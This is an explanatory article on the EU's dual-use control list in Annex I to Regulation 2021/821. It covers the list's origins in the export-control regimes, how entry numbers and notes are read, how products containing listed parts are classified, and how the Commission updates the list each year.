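# The EU dual-use control list (Annex I): how it is made and how it applies to AI chips and software

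## What Annex I is and where its entries come from

Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821 is the European Union's common list of dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military or weapons uses. Exporting a listed item from the EU requires official permission. The 2025 edition filled about 250 pages of the EU's Official Journal and covers items ranging from nuclear reactors and chemical-weapon precursors to lasers, machine tools, chips and computers. Governments negotiated most of the entries in four informal groups of states, known as the multilateral export control regimes, and the EU then wrote the results into its own law.

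Exporters must check Annex I even when nobody in the deal has a military purpose in mind. For example, a Finnish company may sell a university in Singapore a server containing eight AI accelerators, which are chips built for training and running AI models. Before shipping it, the company must find out whether the server, or something inside it, fits a description on the list. If so, the company needs a licence; otherwise, it can usually ship without one.

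### The rule and the words it depends on

Article 2 of the Regulation defines dual-use items as anything usable for both civil and military purposes, along with anything that could help someone design, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. This definition is broad enough to cover lorries and office laptops, so the Regulation relies on the list in Annex I to single out specific items. Article 3(1), as transcribed in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, requires an authorisation to export any dual-use item on that list.

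That sentence doesn't limit the requirement to particular countries, so the Finnish company needs an authorisation to send a listed server to Singapore, Canada or Switzerland. Exporters to close partners may hardly notice the requirement, because the EU has standing permissions called general export authorisations. These cover many items for destinations such as Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the summary of the Regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Exporters must still meet the conditions attached to them. Where no standing permission fits, the exporter applies to the competent authority, the licensing body of the member state where it is established. A Finnish licence is valid for exports from anywhere in the EU's customs territory.

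"Export" covers more than shipping goods. It includes re-exporting goods that came from elsewhere, sending goods out of the EU for processing, and transmitting software or technology electronically. "Technology" here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Emailing a file to someone outside the EU counts, as does making the file available for that person to download or describing controlled technology over the telephone. If the Finnish company later sends its customer design data for the server, that is a second export, and the company has to check the data against the list separately.

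The exporter is usually whoever holds the contract with the foreign recipient and has the power to decide to send the goods out of the EU. For an electronic transfer, it is whoever decides to transmit. A traveller carrying a listed item in her luggage can also be an exporter. Under Article 2, if the contract gives a party outside the EU the right to dispose of the goods, the contracting party inside the EU counts as the exporter, so there is always someone within reach of a European authority.

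A sale from Finland to Germany is not an export. Listed items mostly move freely between member states, though the invoice or contract must state that they are subject to control if they leave the EU. The main exception is Annex IV, a short sub-list of especially sensitive items, such as stealth technology, that need an authorisation even to move between member states. Listing also matters for some deals in which nothing leaves the EU. A broker in Helsinki who arranges a sale of listed goods between two other continents needs an authorisation if the authority has warned her that the goods may be used in a weapons programme. National authorities can also stop listed goods that are passing through the EU on their way to such a use.

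An exporter who has checked Annex I still has to consider catch-all controls and sanctions. Catch-all controls cover unlisted items because of their intended use or user. For example, if the Finnish authority tells the company that its server may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme, the company needs an authorisation whatever the server's specifications. Sanctions target particular buyers or countries. In November 2026, the EU put 15 more Russian entities under tighter restrictions on dual-use goods and advanced technology, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). Sanctions can also ban the supply of items on the dual-use list that would otherwise need only a licence. The EU did this when it re-imposed its ban on supplying dual-use items to Iran, with some exceptions, in an amending regulation on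 EUR-Lex.

Weapons and other goods designed or modified for military use, such as a targeting computer for a tank, belong on the Common Military List of the European Union. A note at the head of Annex I refers exporters to that list in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which contained the 2025 edition of the annex. If either list covers the server in this example, it is Annex I.

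### The four regimes

The oldest regime is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1974 India, which was not a recognised nuclear-weapon state, exploded a nuclear device. The main supplier countries took this as proof that buyers could misuse nuclear technology sold for peaceful purposes, and they began to meet the following year. Their first guidelines, published in 1978, cover items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. These items are on the "trigger list", so called because exporting one triggers a requirement for safeguards (inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency) in the receiving country.

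That turned out to be too narrow. After the 1991 Gulf War, it became clear that Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run a secret weapons programme largely by buying industrial equipment that the guidelines did not cover and using it to build controlled equipment. In response, the Nuclear Suppliers Group created a second list in 1992 for dual-use goods. The group says that before adding an item to that list, its members discuss whether proliferators have sought it, whether governments can control it, and whether control would be useful. They also consider how many suppliers there are and how much of the demand is non-nuclear.

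Iraq also prompted the creation of the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. In 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries put controls on the relevant chemicals, but the controls differed, and buyers soon tried to exploit the differences. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*. The group added biological agents in the early 1990s. Its lists now cover precursors, pathogens and toxins, and the equipment for making either kind of weapon, with related software and technology.

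The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) two years later, in 1987, to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. In 1992 the members extended it to missiles for chemical and biological weapons. The main criteria are payload and range. Rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres fall into the strictest class, and governments are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of them. A second class covers less sensitive parts, materials and dual-use equipment, which governments license case by case.

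The regime that matters most for AI hardware is the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the suburb of The Hague where governments agreed to create it in December 1995. It covers conventional arms and the dual-use goods that help to make or improve them. It replaced CoCom, the Coordinating Committee through which 17 mostly Western states kept strategic technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. When that purpose lapsed, the members dissolved CoCom in March 1994 but kept using its lists nationally until a successor was ready. Unlike CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement is not aimed at any particular state or group of states, according to its *About Us*, and Russia and several former Warsaw Pact states were among its founders.

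Wassenaar's first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because the members could not reach consensus on everything, and they did not finish the founding document until July. According to the secretariat's account in the WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the dual-use list has more than 1,000 items in nine categories, from special materials to aerospace, with electronics third and computers fourth. Annex I uses the same nine categories and adds a nuclear category before them. Wassenaar's technical experts therefore drafted most of the text the Finnish company will read.

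All four regimes decide by consensus. The Australia Group sometimes changes its lists between meetings by a silence procedure, which is still consensus because a proposal passes only if nobody objects before a deadline. One country can therefore block any proposal, as the Arms Control Association points out about Wassenaar. This makes membership as important as what the regimes cover. The membership details below come from the regimes' own participant lists.

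| Regime | Began | Subject | Participants | EU member states outside | Place of the EU itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear items and related dual-use goods | 48 states | None | Observer (the Commission) |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the EU | None | Full participant |
| MTCR | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their technology | 35 states | Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | None |
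| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 states | Cyprus | None |

*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) notes that Russia belongs to all four regimes except the Australia Group, and that the other three have found it increasingly hard to make progress since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Australia Group has been the most consistent at agreeing changes to its lists. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Russia, though under heavy EU sanctions, can therefore veto changes to the chip and computer entries in the regime where they originate. For this reason, the EU has since 2025 also listed items that its member states accepted without the agreement of the whole regime.

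The last column of the table shows the EU's own status in each regime. The EU has full voting rights in the Australia Group, alongside its member states. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Commission can attend meetings without a vote. It has no formal place in the other two regimes, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) confirms, and neither has an observer category that it could use. So in the regime that produces most of the text about computing hardware, 26 member states speak as individual governments, while the Commission, which will turn the outcome into EU law, has no seat.

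### Promises and treaties

A regime decision has no legal force. The MTCR calls itself an informal political understanding that imposes no legally binding obligations on its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes itself as voluntary and therefore uses "participating government" instead of "member". Participants in the Australia Group also take on no legal duties, according to its secretariat's chapter in the WTO's *Australia Group*. Wassenaar's secretariat uses the phrase "politically binding", which means that a government that ignores a list it agreed to will displease its partners, but no court can enforce the commitment. Governments, not the regimes, grant or refuse licences, each under its own law, so two participants can reach different decisions about the same item and buyer.

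The regimes try to limit the damage from such differences. Australia Group participants promise that if one of them refuses a licence, the others will consult it before approving an essentially identical application. The MTCR has a similar "no undercut" policy. Wassenaar is looser. Its members report certain refusals to each other, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

The fifth source of Annex I is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans chemical weapons and sets rules for trade in the chemicals on its schedules. Unlike the other four sources, it is a treaty, and it legally binds the states that have ratified it. This difference matters in international law but not to an exporter, because an entry that began as a political understanding among missile-producing countries has the same force in Annex I as one that began in a treaty. Article 17 of the Regulation,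 which governs changes to the list, mentions the member states' "obligations and commitments" together.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every state to have effective domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery, including controls over "related materials". The resolution has no product list. It defines related materials as those that relevant treaties and arrangements cover or that states have put on national lists, a definition that an earlier EU regulation repeated (reproduced in Eurlexa, 2014). The duty to control is therefore binding, but much of what states must control is decided by bodies whose decisions are not binding. The resolution does not cover the purely conventional side of Wassenaar's work, so for a server whose military value lies in, say, processing drone footage,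 the only international commitment is political.

### Why the list is an EU regulation

Separate national lists would work poorly in the single market, although each member state could in principle copy the regime lists into its own law, as Japan and Canada do. Goods move between member states without export checks, so a company could export a controlled server through whichever country had been slowest to update its list or had worded the entry most loosely. Buyers of chemicals had quickly found such gaps in 1984.

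Annex I applies directly in every member state because it is part of an EU regulation. The act that contained the 2025 list ends by stating that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so no national parliament had to pass anything for it to take effect. The EU can do this under its powers over external trade, in Article 207(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. According to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2021/821* (2021), a common system is necessary to ensure that the member states and the Union keep their international commitments. The Commission keeps the list current through delegated regulations, which are binding acts that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the Council of member-state governments can stop.

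Annex I binds exporters even in member states that are outside the regime an entry comes from. Cyprus has no vote in Wassenaar, yet a Cypriot exporter must follow every Wassenaar entry in Annex I, just as a French one does. Likewise, nine member states, including Estonia and Romania, are outside the MTCR, but their exporters must follow its missile technology entries. Three of the nine, Cyprus, Estonia and Latvia, have unilaterally declared that they adhere to the MTCR's guidelines. The MTCR's *Membership* lists them as adherents, a status that needs no one's consent and brings no vote.

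Annex I is the same across the EU, but national authorities decide on individual licences, weighing the end use, the risk of diversion, and their own country's foreign and security policy. Two companies in different member states may therefore get different decisions on exporting identical servers to the same customer, even though the same entry applies. Under Article 9, a member state may also use a national control list to control items beyond Annex I for reasons of public security or human rights.

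### From 1994 to the present Regulation

The Council adopted the first common European rules on dual-use exports on 19 December 1994, in two instruments (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2021). Regulation 3381/94 set out the export controls under trade law. The list of goods was annexed to Decision 94/942/CFSP, which was part of the common foreign and security policy, where governments act largely by agreement among themselves. The split reflected the unsettled question of whether export controls on sensitive goods were a matter of trade, and so for the Community, or of security, and so for the states. In 2000 a single regulation replaced both instruments and put the subject under trade.

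Regulation 428/2009, of 5 May 2009, came next. Its title added transfer, brokering and transit to the 1994 title, which mentioned only exports, and this gives a fair idea of what had changed. The additions of brokering and transit trace back to Resolution 1540, which had called on states to control goods in transit and the middlemen who arrange deals. The 2009 regulation governed European dual-use exports for twelve years and was amended repeatedly.

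The Commission proposed a successor in 2016. Parliament and Council reached an informal agreement on 9 November 2020, according to European Sources Online, and the new act, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, entered into force on 9 September 2021. It is a recast, a new legal act that takes over the old text and its amendments and repeals the original. It added technical assistance to the title and introduced a control on unlisted cyber-surveillance tools that may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations. It kept the basic design, in which items on a single list, drawn from commitments made elsewhere, need an authorisation to be exported.

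The list has changed much more often than the Regulation it belongs to. The current edition of Annex I, in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, has applied since 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from the customs software maker AEB. The Finnish company has to consult this edition. The Commission is now also evaluating how the Regulation itself has worked overall, and has opened a public consultation as part of that evaluation (European Commission, *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*).

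## How to read an entry on the list

Every entry in Annex I has a five-character number, such as 3A225, followed by a technical description. Whether a product is listed depends only on the description. The number shows the subject of the entry and usually its source, so it helps an exporter find the right pages.

### The number

The first digit is the category:

- 0: nuclear items, such as reactors and their fuel
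- 1: special materials, including chemicals and pathogens
- 2: materials processing, such as machine tools
- 3: electronics, including chips
- 4: computers
- 5: telecoms equipment and encryption
- 6: lasers and sensors
- 7: navigation equipment and aircraft electronics
- 8: marine equipment, such as submersibles
- 9: rockets, drones and engines

The letter gives the product group: A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Chips are therefore in 3A, the machines that make them in 3B, and their design data in 3E. Germany's notes on its national export list, *Anwendung der Ausfuhrliste*, explain the categories and groups and confirm that the German numbering is modelled on Annex I.

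The next digit shows where the entry came from: 0 for the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1 for the MTCR, 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 3 for the Australia Group and 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 2025, the digit 5 has marked the additional commitments that member states accepted outside Wassenaar's consensus. The last two digits are a serial number.

The general notes at the front of Annex I do not explain the source digit, but AEB's guide for exporters gives the meanings of 0 to 3. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the US list, provides official support. It uses the same kind of number and assigns 1 to missile technology, 2 to nuclear non-proliferation, and 3 to chemical and biological weapons. Readers can also check an entry's source regime on the UK government's own list (2025), which marks it with a code letter.

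| Entry | Category and group | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A001 | Electronics, equipment and components | Wassenaar Arrangement | A long list of electronic items, including certain integrated circuits |
| 3A101 | Electronics, equipment and components | MTCR | Electronics outside 3A001, such as rugged analogue-to-digital converters usable in missiles |
| 3A225 | Electronics, equipment and components | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors |
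| 2B352 | Materials processing, test and production equipment | Australia Group | Equipment for handling biological materials, such as fermenters |
| 3A501 | Electronics, equipment and components | Additional commitments | Further electronic components, including some advanced chips |

A full classification also includes the paragraph, because one entry can cover very different products. Entry 2B352, for example, covers both fermenters (2B352.b) and peptide synthesisers (2B352.j), according to Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list*.

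Category 0 is an exception to the source-digit rule. The digit in 0C001, which covers uranium, would suggest Wassenaar, but the entry comes from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list. A product can also appear in more than one series. Maraging steel, a very strong alloy, is in both 1C116 and 1C216 because missile builders and nuclear programmes both want it. An exporter who finds a product in one series should still read the others.

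### The wording

The description of frequency changers in 3A225 shows most of the drafting conventions. A frequency changer controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of the electricity supplied to it. Factories use high-frequency ones to drive machine-tool spindles, and the gas centrifuges that enrich uranium need them too.

To fall under 3A225, a frequency changer must be usable as a motor drive and have all three of these characteristics: a multiphase output of at least 40 volt-amperes, operation at 600 hertz or more, and frequency control better than 0.2%. A drive that reaches 1,000 hertz but holds its frequency only to within 1% is outside the entry. Other entries say "any of the following", so one characteristic is enough.

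The English text follows the Official Journal's house style for numbers, with a comma before decimals and a thin space between thousands. A limit printed as "1,250 kg" would therefore mean one and a quarter kilograms.

Below the main text of an entry there may be three kinds of addition:

- A **Note** changes what the entry covers and is as binding as the rest of it. The Note to 3A225 excludes frequency changers whose hardware or software keeps their performance below the thresholds.
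- A **Technical Note** explains a term or a method of measurement. In 3A225 it gives other names for the same device, such as "inverter" and "variable speed drive".
- An **N.B.** is usually a cross-reference. Under 3A225 it directs the reader to 3D225, which covers software that removes such performance limits. A company could therefore find that its restricted drive is unlisted but the software that unlocks it is listed.

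Quotation marks show that a term has a special meaning. If the marks are double, the definition is at the front of the annex, with the numbers of the categories that use the term. If they are single, the definition is in a Technical Note to the entry. These definitions are often narrower than ordinary usage. In the European Commission's 2025 edition, "biological agents" are pathogens or toxins selected or modified to cause casualties, degrade equipment, or damage crops or the environment, which excludes baker's yeast. "Civil aircraft" are only those that EU or Wassenaar states include for civil use in their published airworthiness lists.

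"Specially designed" is harder, because it appears throughout Annex I without quotation marks and has no general definition there. Many entries cover a machine together with its "specially designed components", and the exporter has to decide which parts count. A rotor whose shape and tolerances engineers worked out for a listed machine probably counts, but an ordinary bolt used in that machine does not. Most of the difficulty is with parts between these extremes. Under the MTCR's technical annex, equipment is specially designed for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The EU did not copy that definition into Annex I, so an exporter can't rely on it for the whole list. The safest course is to record why the part has its features and to ask the authority if it is unclear whether the part counts.

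Translation can introduce errors too. In June 2026 the European Commission corrected mistakes in eight language versions of the list, including Dutch, Greek and Swedish. One mistake, in the chipmaking entry 3B501, concerned the type of filter and changed what the entry controlled. A threshold or term that looks odd is worth checking against another language version.

### A listed part inside an unlisted product

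General Note 2 covers unlisted products that contain a listed component. The exporter should treat such a product as needing an authorisation if the listed component is the "principal element" of the product and "can feasibly be removed or used for other purposes". Without this rule, companies could easily avoid the list by putting a listed component inside an unlisted product.

The note sets no percentage for deciding what counts as the principal element. Its N.B. tells exporters to weigh the quantity, value and technological know-how of the listed components, along with any other special circumstances. (This N.B. is more than a cross-reference.)

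Suppose an Italian company makes a bench for testing small electric motors. No entry covers the bench, but its power comes from a frequency changer that meets 3A225. The changer accounts for €35,000 of the bench's €50,000 price. The rest is a steel frame, sensors and a screen. A technician could unbolt the changer in an afternoon and use it to run other motors. Most of the value and know-how is in the changer, and it is easy to remove, so the company should apply for a licence.

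Suppose the company instead puts the same changer into a €2 million woodworking line, where it drives one spindle among dozens. The changer is just as easy to unbolt, but it is a small part of the line by any measure, so General Note 2 would not normally apply. It could apply if the buyer wanted the line without most of its woodworking machinery, because that would suggest that the buyer was buying the line to get the changer. Any spare changers the company ships are listed items in their own right, so General Note 2 is not relevant to them.

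The Council of the EU (2025) adopted the general notes of Annex I when it drafted a new version of one sanctions annex, but expressly left out General Note 2. Under that annex, an unlisted product containing a listed component stays outside the specific restrictions. An exporter may therefore find that the same product is controlled under Annex I but not covered by those restrictions.

Under the other general notes, used goods count the same as new ones, so a company clearing out old laboratory equipment has to check it against the list. For chemicals, the structural formula matters more than the name or the CAS number (a registry number used to identify substances). A hydrate of a listed chemical may have its own CAS number and still be listed.

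### Classifying a product

The German licensing authority, BAFA (2021), advises companies to use the structure of Annex I to narrow the search and to give the work to people with suitable technical expertise. In practice, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. Gather the product's technical data. A sales brochure is rarely enough, since an entry may depend on a figure that customers never ask about.
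2. Check whether the product belongs on the military list instead.
3. Find the possible entries by category and group, then read across the source series. For an electronic component, that means the 3A entries beginning with 0, 1, 2 and 5.
4. Compare the product with every condition in each possible entry, including the notes and defined terms.
5. Look inside the product for listed components, and apply General Note 2. Check any encryption function against Part 2 of Category 5, even if it is a minor feature.
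6. Classify separately any software or technical data that will go to the customer.
7. If nothing in Annex I fits, check the national control list. Finland, Germany, France and several other member states have their own controls on emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.
8. Write down the result, the reasons and the edition of the list, and repeat the check when the list changes.

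The catch-all controls and sanctions come after these steps.

BAFA's alphabetical index of the lists can help with the third step, but only if the reader looks up the exact word. A company that looks up "inverter" may not find an entry headed "frequency changers". BAFA therefore warns that the index is no substitute for reading the list.

A manufacturer's data sheet, a consultant's opinion or a software tool may help, but the exporter remains responsible for the result. German exporters have to check before every export, and a mistake can be a criminal offence.

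An exporter who is still unsure can ask the competent authority, though the procedure differs between member states. In Germany, a company can ask BAFA for an *Auskunft zur Güterliste*, a technical opinion confirming that goods are not on Annex I or the national list. The company fills in a separate field for each product and should attach data sheets or a technical description. The opinion is valid for one year, and the company can extend it online a year at a time. It lapses immediately if a change to the lists brings any of the goods under control.

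BAFA does not generally issue these opinions for whole catalogues, complete plants such as refineries, or goods that are far from matching any entry. It also refuses them for a single planned sale, since the company should apply for an export licence instead. The opinion is therefore most useful to a company that regularly sells a product just below a threshold.

### Customs codes and US numbers

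The customs code that exporters already need for each shipment is often not enough to determine whether a product is listed. Customs codes group goods by broad type, mainly for tariffs and statistics, while Annex I lists them by technical performance. For example, a listed frequency changer and an ordinary unlisted one can have the same code.

Correlation tables match customs codes to possible Annex I entries. The Commission publishes one as a spreadsheet, which AEB describes as legally non-binding. Germany has its own, BAFA's *Neufassung des Umschlüsselungsverzeichnisses zum Anhang I der EU-Dual-Use-Verordnung und zur Ausfuhrliste* (2023). BAFA assigns the laser diodes in 6A005 to a single code, but it can't do the same for maraging steel, whose code depends on the form in which the company ships it. Specially designed components are even harder to match, because a part that Annex I describes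 only by its purpose could have almost any code.

BAFA gives the example of an industrial furnace with a programmable controller in a separate cabinet. Customs officials classify the two together as one furnace installation, so the controller has no customs code of its own. For export control, BAFA examines the furnace and the controller separately, and the controller may be the listed item. A company that looked up only the furnace's code could miss the controller.

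A match in a correlation table is therefore a reason to read the entry, but a product without a match may still be controlled. The Slovenian government similarly notes in its sanctions guidance that goods can be subject to dual-use restrictions even if their customs code does not appear in the sanctions regulation. The tables can also be out of date, since the Commission has to revise its table each time the list changes.

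Readers can also mistake a US classification number for an EU one, because American suppliers often print US numbers on their data sheets and "3A001" looks the same in both systems. Many entries share a regime text, but the US and the EU write their own lists and can change them at different times. The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes adds a cross-reference where a US entry and its EU counterpart differ in scope. US rules also define "specially designed", but applying that definition to a component may not settle its status under the EU list.

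Some US numbers have no EU counterpart. In the US system, a 5 after the letter marks items that the Department of Commerce has itself decided to control, while in Annex I it marks the member states' additional commitments. A 9 after the letter in a US number marks a control that the United States imposes alone, as with 2B991. Germany uses the numbers 901 to 999 for its own national entries, and 9E991 appears on both the German and the US lists, although the two governments created those entries independently. A European exporter can use a supplier's US number to find a likely page of Annex I, but must then compare the product with the EU text. The US number may still matter, because American re-export rules can apply to US-made goods after they reach Europe.

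## How the list is updated

A new edition of Annex I has come out every November for the past three years. An ordinary change starts as one government's proposal in one of the regimes, usually more than a year earlier. In 2025, for example, the EU added peptide synthesisers (entry 2B352.j), which are machines that join amino acids into short chains called peptides. Drug companies need these machines, but some toxins are also peptides.

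### Agreement in the regime

Entry 2B352 comes from the Australia Group, so the group's members had to agree on the control first. A participating government proposes wording for the entry and argues for it. Technical specialists from the other governments then review the proposal. For a machine like this one, they have to work out which models could make a dangerous quantity of toxin, and whether a threshold can separate those from the small ones in university laboratories.

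Officials from EU governments also confer with each other in the Council's Working Party on Dual-Use Goods. The document register in the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) lists a technical assessment of Australia Group proposals among the papers for the working party's meeting of 27 January 2026.

The group decides by consensus, so a government with doubts can hold out for a higher threshold or an exemption, or block the change. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* dates the regime decisions behind the 2025 edition to 2024. At that point the control on synthesisers was a political commitment, and Annex I did not yet require a licence to export them.

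Not every regime contributes to every edition. Helder's *EU updates dual use export control list* (2025) names all four as sources of the 2025 changes. For 2026 the Commission named Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but not the missile regime, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

### From the Commission to the Official Journal

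The Commission turns the agreement into law. Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), it must amend Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that the member states, or the EU itself, have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. It therefore has little freedom over the content. It can't leave out the synthesisers because a European manufacturer complains, or add another laboratory machine only because its own staff think it dangerous. There is a dispute about what "commitments" covers when a regime is deadlocked, but this did not affect the synthesisers, which the Australia Group had agreed to control.

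The Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states before it adopts an update. The Regulation also provides for a Dual-Use Coordination Group, chaired by a Commission representative and made up of one person appointed by each member state. The group can set up smaller technical groups to work on Annex I, and these should consult exporters where appropriate. The experts only advise, but the Commission has good reason to listen to them because their governments also sit in the Council, which can stop the act after the Commission adopts it.

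Those governments may start discussing an edition long before the Commission adopts it. The Austrian Parliament's register shows that the Council working party had a paper on the 2026 update in January and a revised one in April. The April paper is marked "LIMITE", which means the Council does not automatically release it to the public. Companies outside the consultations therefore tend to see the full text only when the Commission adopts it.

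The Commission adopted the 2025 edition on 8 September 2025. It must notify Parliament and the Council at the same time, and each then has two months to object. Either can extend this period by two months. If both tell the Commission before the deadline that they will not object, the new edition can enter into force sooner.

A single member state could have blocked the synthesiser entry in the Australia Group, but it can't block it at this stage. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council needs a qualified majority to object, and Parliament needs a majority of all its members.

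Parliament and the Council can reject the act but cannot amend it. Because each update contains the whole of Annex I, an objection to one chip entry would also block the new controls on synthesisers and everything else new in that edition, and the old edition would stay in force. Neither institution has yet blocked a list update under the present Regulation. The international trade committee takes the lead in Parliament. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, lists it as the lead committee for the 2021 update, which then entered into force.

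The last step is publication in the Official Journal. The 2025 edition was published on Friday 14 November 2025, and Article 2 of the act, reproduced in the European Commission's *List of dual-use items* (2025), brought it into force the next day, with no transition period for contracts already signed. A company exporting a synthesiser covered by the new entry to Brazil therefore needed a licence under Annex I from that Saturday, even if it had signed the contract earlier. The two months of scrutiny are the only warning exporters get, and companies with long delivery times can use them to check which open orders will need a licence.

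### Why the Commission replaces the whole annex

The Commission's first update under the present Regulation replaced the whole annex to make references easier, according to the text on Eurlexa. The act took up 260 pages of the Official Journal. Listing only the changed lines would have made it much shorter, but exporters and customs officers would then have had to piece together the current list from the original and every later amendment. In its memorandum for the act, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission wrote that it should consolidate the list and publish it at regular intervals.

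A new edition of the list doesn't mark what has changed. The Commission publishes a summary of the changes, and AEB passes on the main points of the 2026 summary to its customers. The summary lists the more important new items, such as equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium on chips, but describes other changes only in general terms, such as amended control parameters and updated definitions. A company whose product was just below a threshold last year therefore has to compare the old and new entries to find out whether it still is.

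If the Commission amends an Annex I entry whose items are also on Annex IV, the sub-list for trade between member states, it must amend Annex IV to match. Otherwise the two annexes could describe the same item differently, and a company might not know whether it could send the item to another member state without a licence. The Commission amended both annexes in the 2021 update, according to Parltrack.

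The Commission also reviews Annex IV separately from time to time, and the regimes' decisions alone aren't enough to add an item to it. Annex IV restricts trade inside the single market, so the Commission has to consider whether the item is sensitive enough for the member states' public policy or public security interests to justify the restriction. Most new entries in Annex I are not added to Annex IV. The synthesisers were not, so an Irish company can still send one to Germany without a licence.

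The same rule on matching changes applies to Annex II, which sets out the EU's general export authorisations. The Commission can also remove items from these standing permissions and add or remove destinations, but it can't add items by delegated regulation. Adding items would take a new act of Parliament and the Council.

### How long it takes

The table lists the new editions of Annex I since 2021, along with one act that changed only the general authorisations. The dates up to 2025 come from a report the European Commission sent to Parliament and the Council in July 2026. The 2026 edition's adoption date comes from *EU-Dual-Use-Kontrollliste* (Bollhalder, 2026), and its publication date comes from AEB. The table omits a June 2026 translation correction, which did not produce a new edition.

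| Delegated regulation | Adopted | Published | Days between | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1 | 20 October 2021 | 6 January 2022 | 78 | New edition of Annex I |
| 2022/699 | 3 May 2022 | 4 May 2022 | 1 | Removed Russia as a destination from the general export authorisations |
| 2023/66 | 21 October 2022 | 11 January 2023 | 82 | New edition |
| 2023/996 | 23 February 2023 | 25 May 2023 | 91 | New edition |
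| 2023/2616 | 15 September 2023 | 15 December 2023 | 91 | New edition |
| 2024/2547 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 | 63 | New edition |
| 2025/2003 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 67 | New edition |
| 2026/2288 | 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 66 | New edition |

The European Commission updated the list six times between 9 September 2021 and 9 December 2025, and the 2026 edition is the seventh update. The Commission's report mistakenly counts seven updates in that period in addition to the Russia act, although the seven acts it names include that act.

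The list has been updated annually since 2024. Updates were less regular before then. The EU published three editions in 2023 alone, so an exporter who had checked a product in February of that year had to check it again in May and in December.

The longer wait is between a regime's decision and the Commission's adoption of it, which the table doesn't show. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the 2021 update included changes the regimes made up to the end of 2020. A change agreed on the last day of 2020 would have waited a year and six days for publication, and one agreed earlier that year would have waited longer.

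The 2025 edition was somewhat faster. It took effect on 15 November 2025 and reflected decisions made during 2024, so those decisions took about 10.5 to 22.5 months to become law. The synthesisers fall somewhere in that range. The 2026 edition took effect on 20 November 2026 and reflected decisions from 2025, so its range is almost the same.

Most of this time passes before adoption. For a decision made on the last day of 2024, the Commission took 251 days to adopt the act, which took effect 68 days later. Shortening the objection period would therefore save little time. The Commission could save more by adopting updates more often, but each new edition requires another full translation and another round of checks by every exporter. In the memorandum for its September 2023 update, the European Commission (2023) wrote that keeping the list current requires "timely updates", but it did not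 set a deadline.

In an emergency, Article 17 lets the Commission use a faster procedure to remove destinations from the general export authorisations, but not to add items to Annex I. An act adopted this way takes effect without delay, and the Commission repeals it if Parliament or the Council objects afterwards. The Russia act, which appeared in the Official Journal the day after adoption, fits that description. Once an act adding a new chip or machine is adopted, it can take effect sooner only if both Parliament and the Council say early that they will not object.

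### The Commission's five-year power

The Commission's power to amend the list runs for five-year periods, the first of which began on 9 September 2021. Article 18 renews the power automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the period ends. Either can also revoke the power at any time, but acts already in force would remain valid.

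If the power lapsed, the existing list would stay in force, but it would soon be out of date. Parliament and the Council would have to negotiate and pass every change as ordinary legislation. The present Regulation took from 2016 to 2021 to go through that procedure, although it was far larger than a list update.

The Commission had to report on its use of the power at least nine months before the end of the period, so by about 9 December 2025, to help Parliament and the Council decide about renewal. The report is dated 24 July 2026, more than seven months late. Parliament and the Council had until about 9 June 2026 to oppose renewal, so they had to decide without it. Although that deadline had passed, the report argues that there is "a clear need for a tacit extension".

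The Commission's power to update the list appears to have been renewed until September 2031. Tacit renewal requires no decision or announcement, so the evidence is how the institutions behaved. In late July, about six weeks after the deadline for opposing renewal, the Commission mentioned no objection. Bollhalder reports that it then adopted the 2026 edition on 14 September, a few days after the first period ended. Parliament and the Council did not object to that act, and it became law in November.

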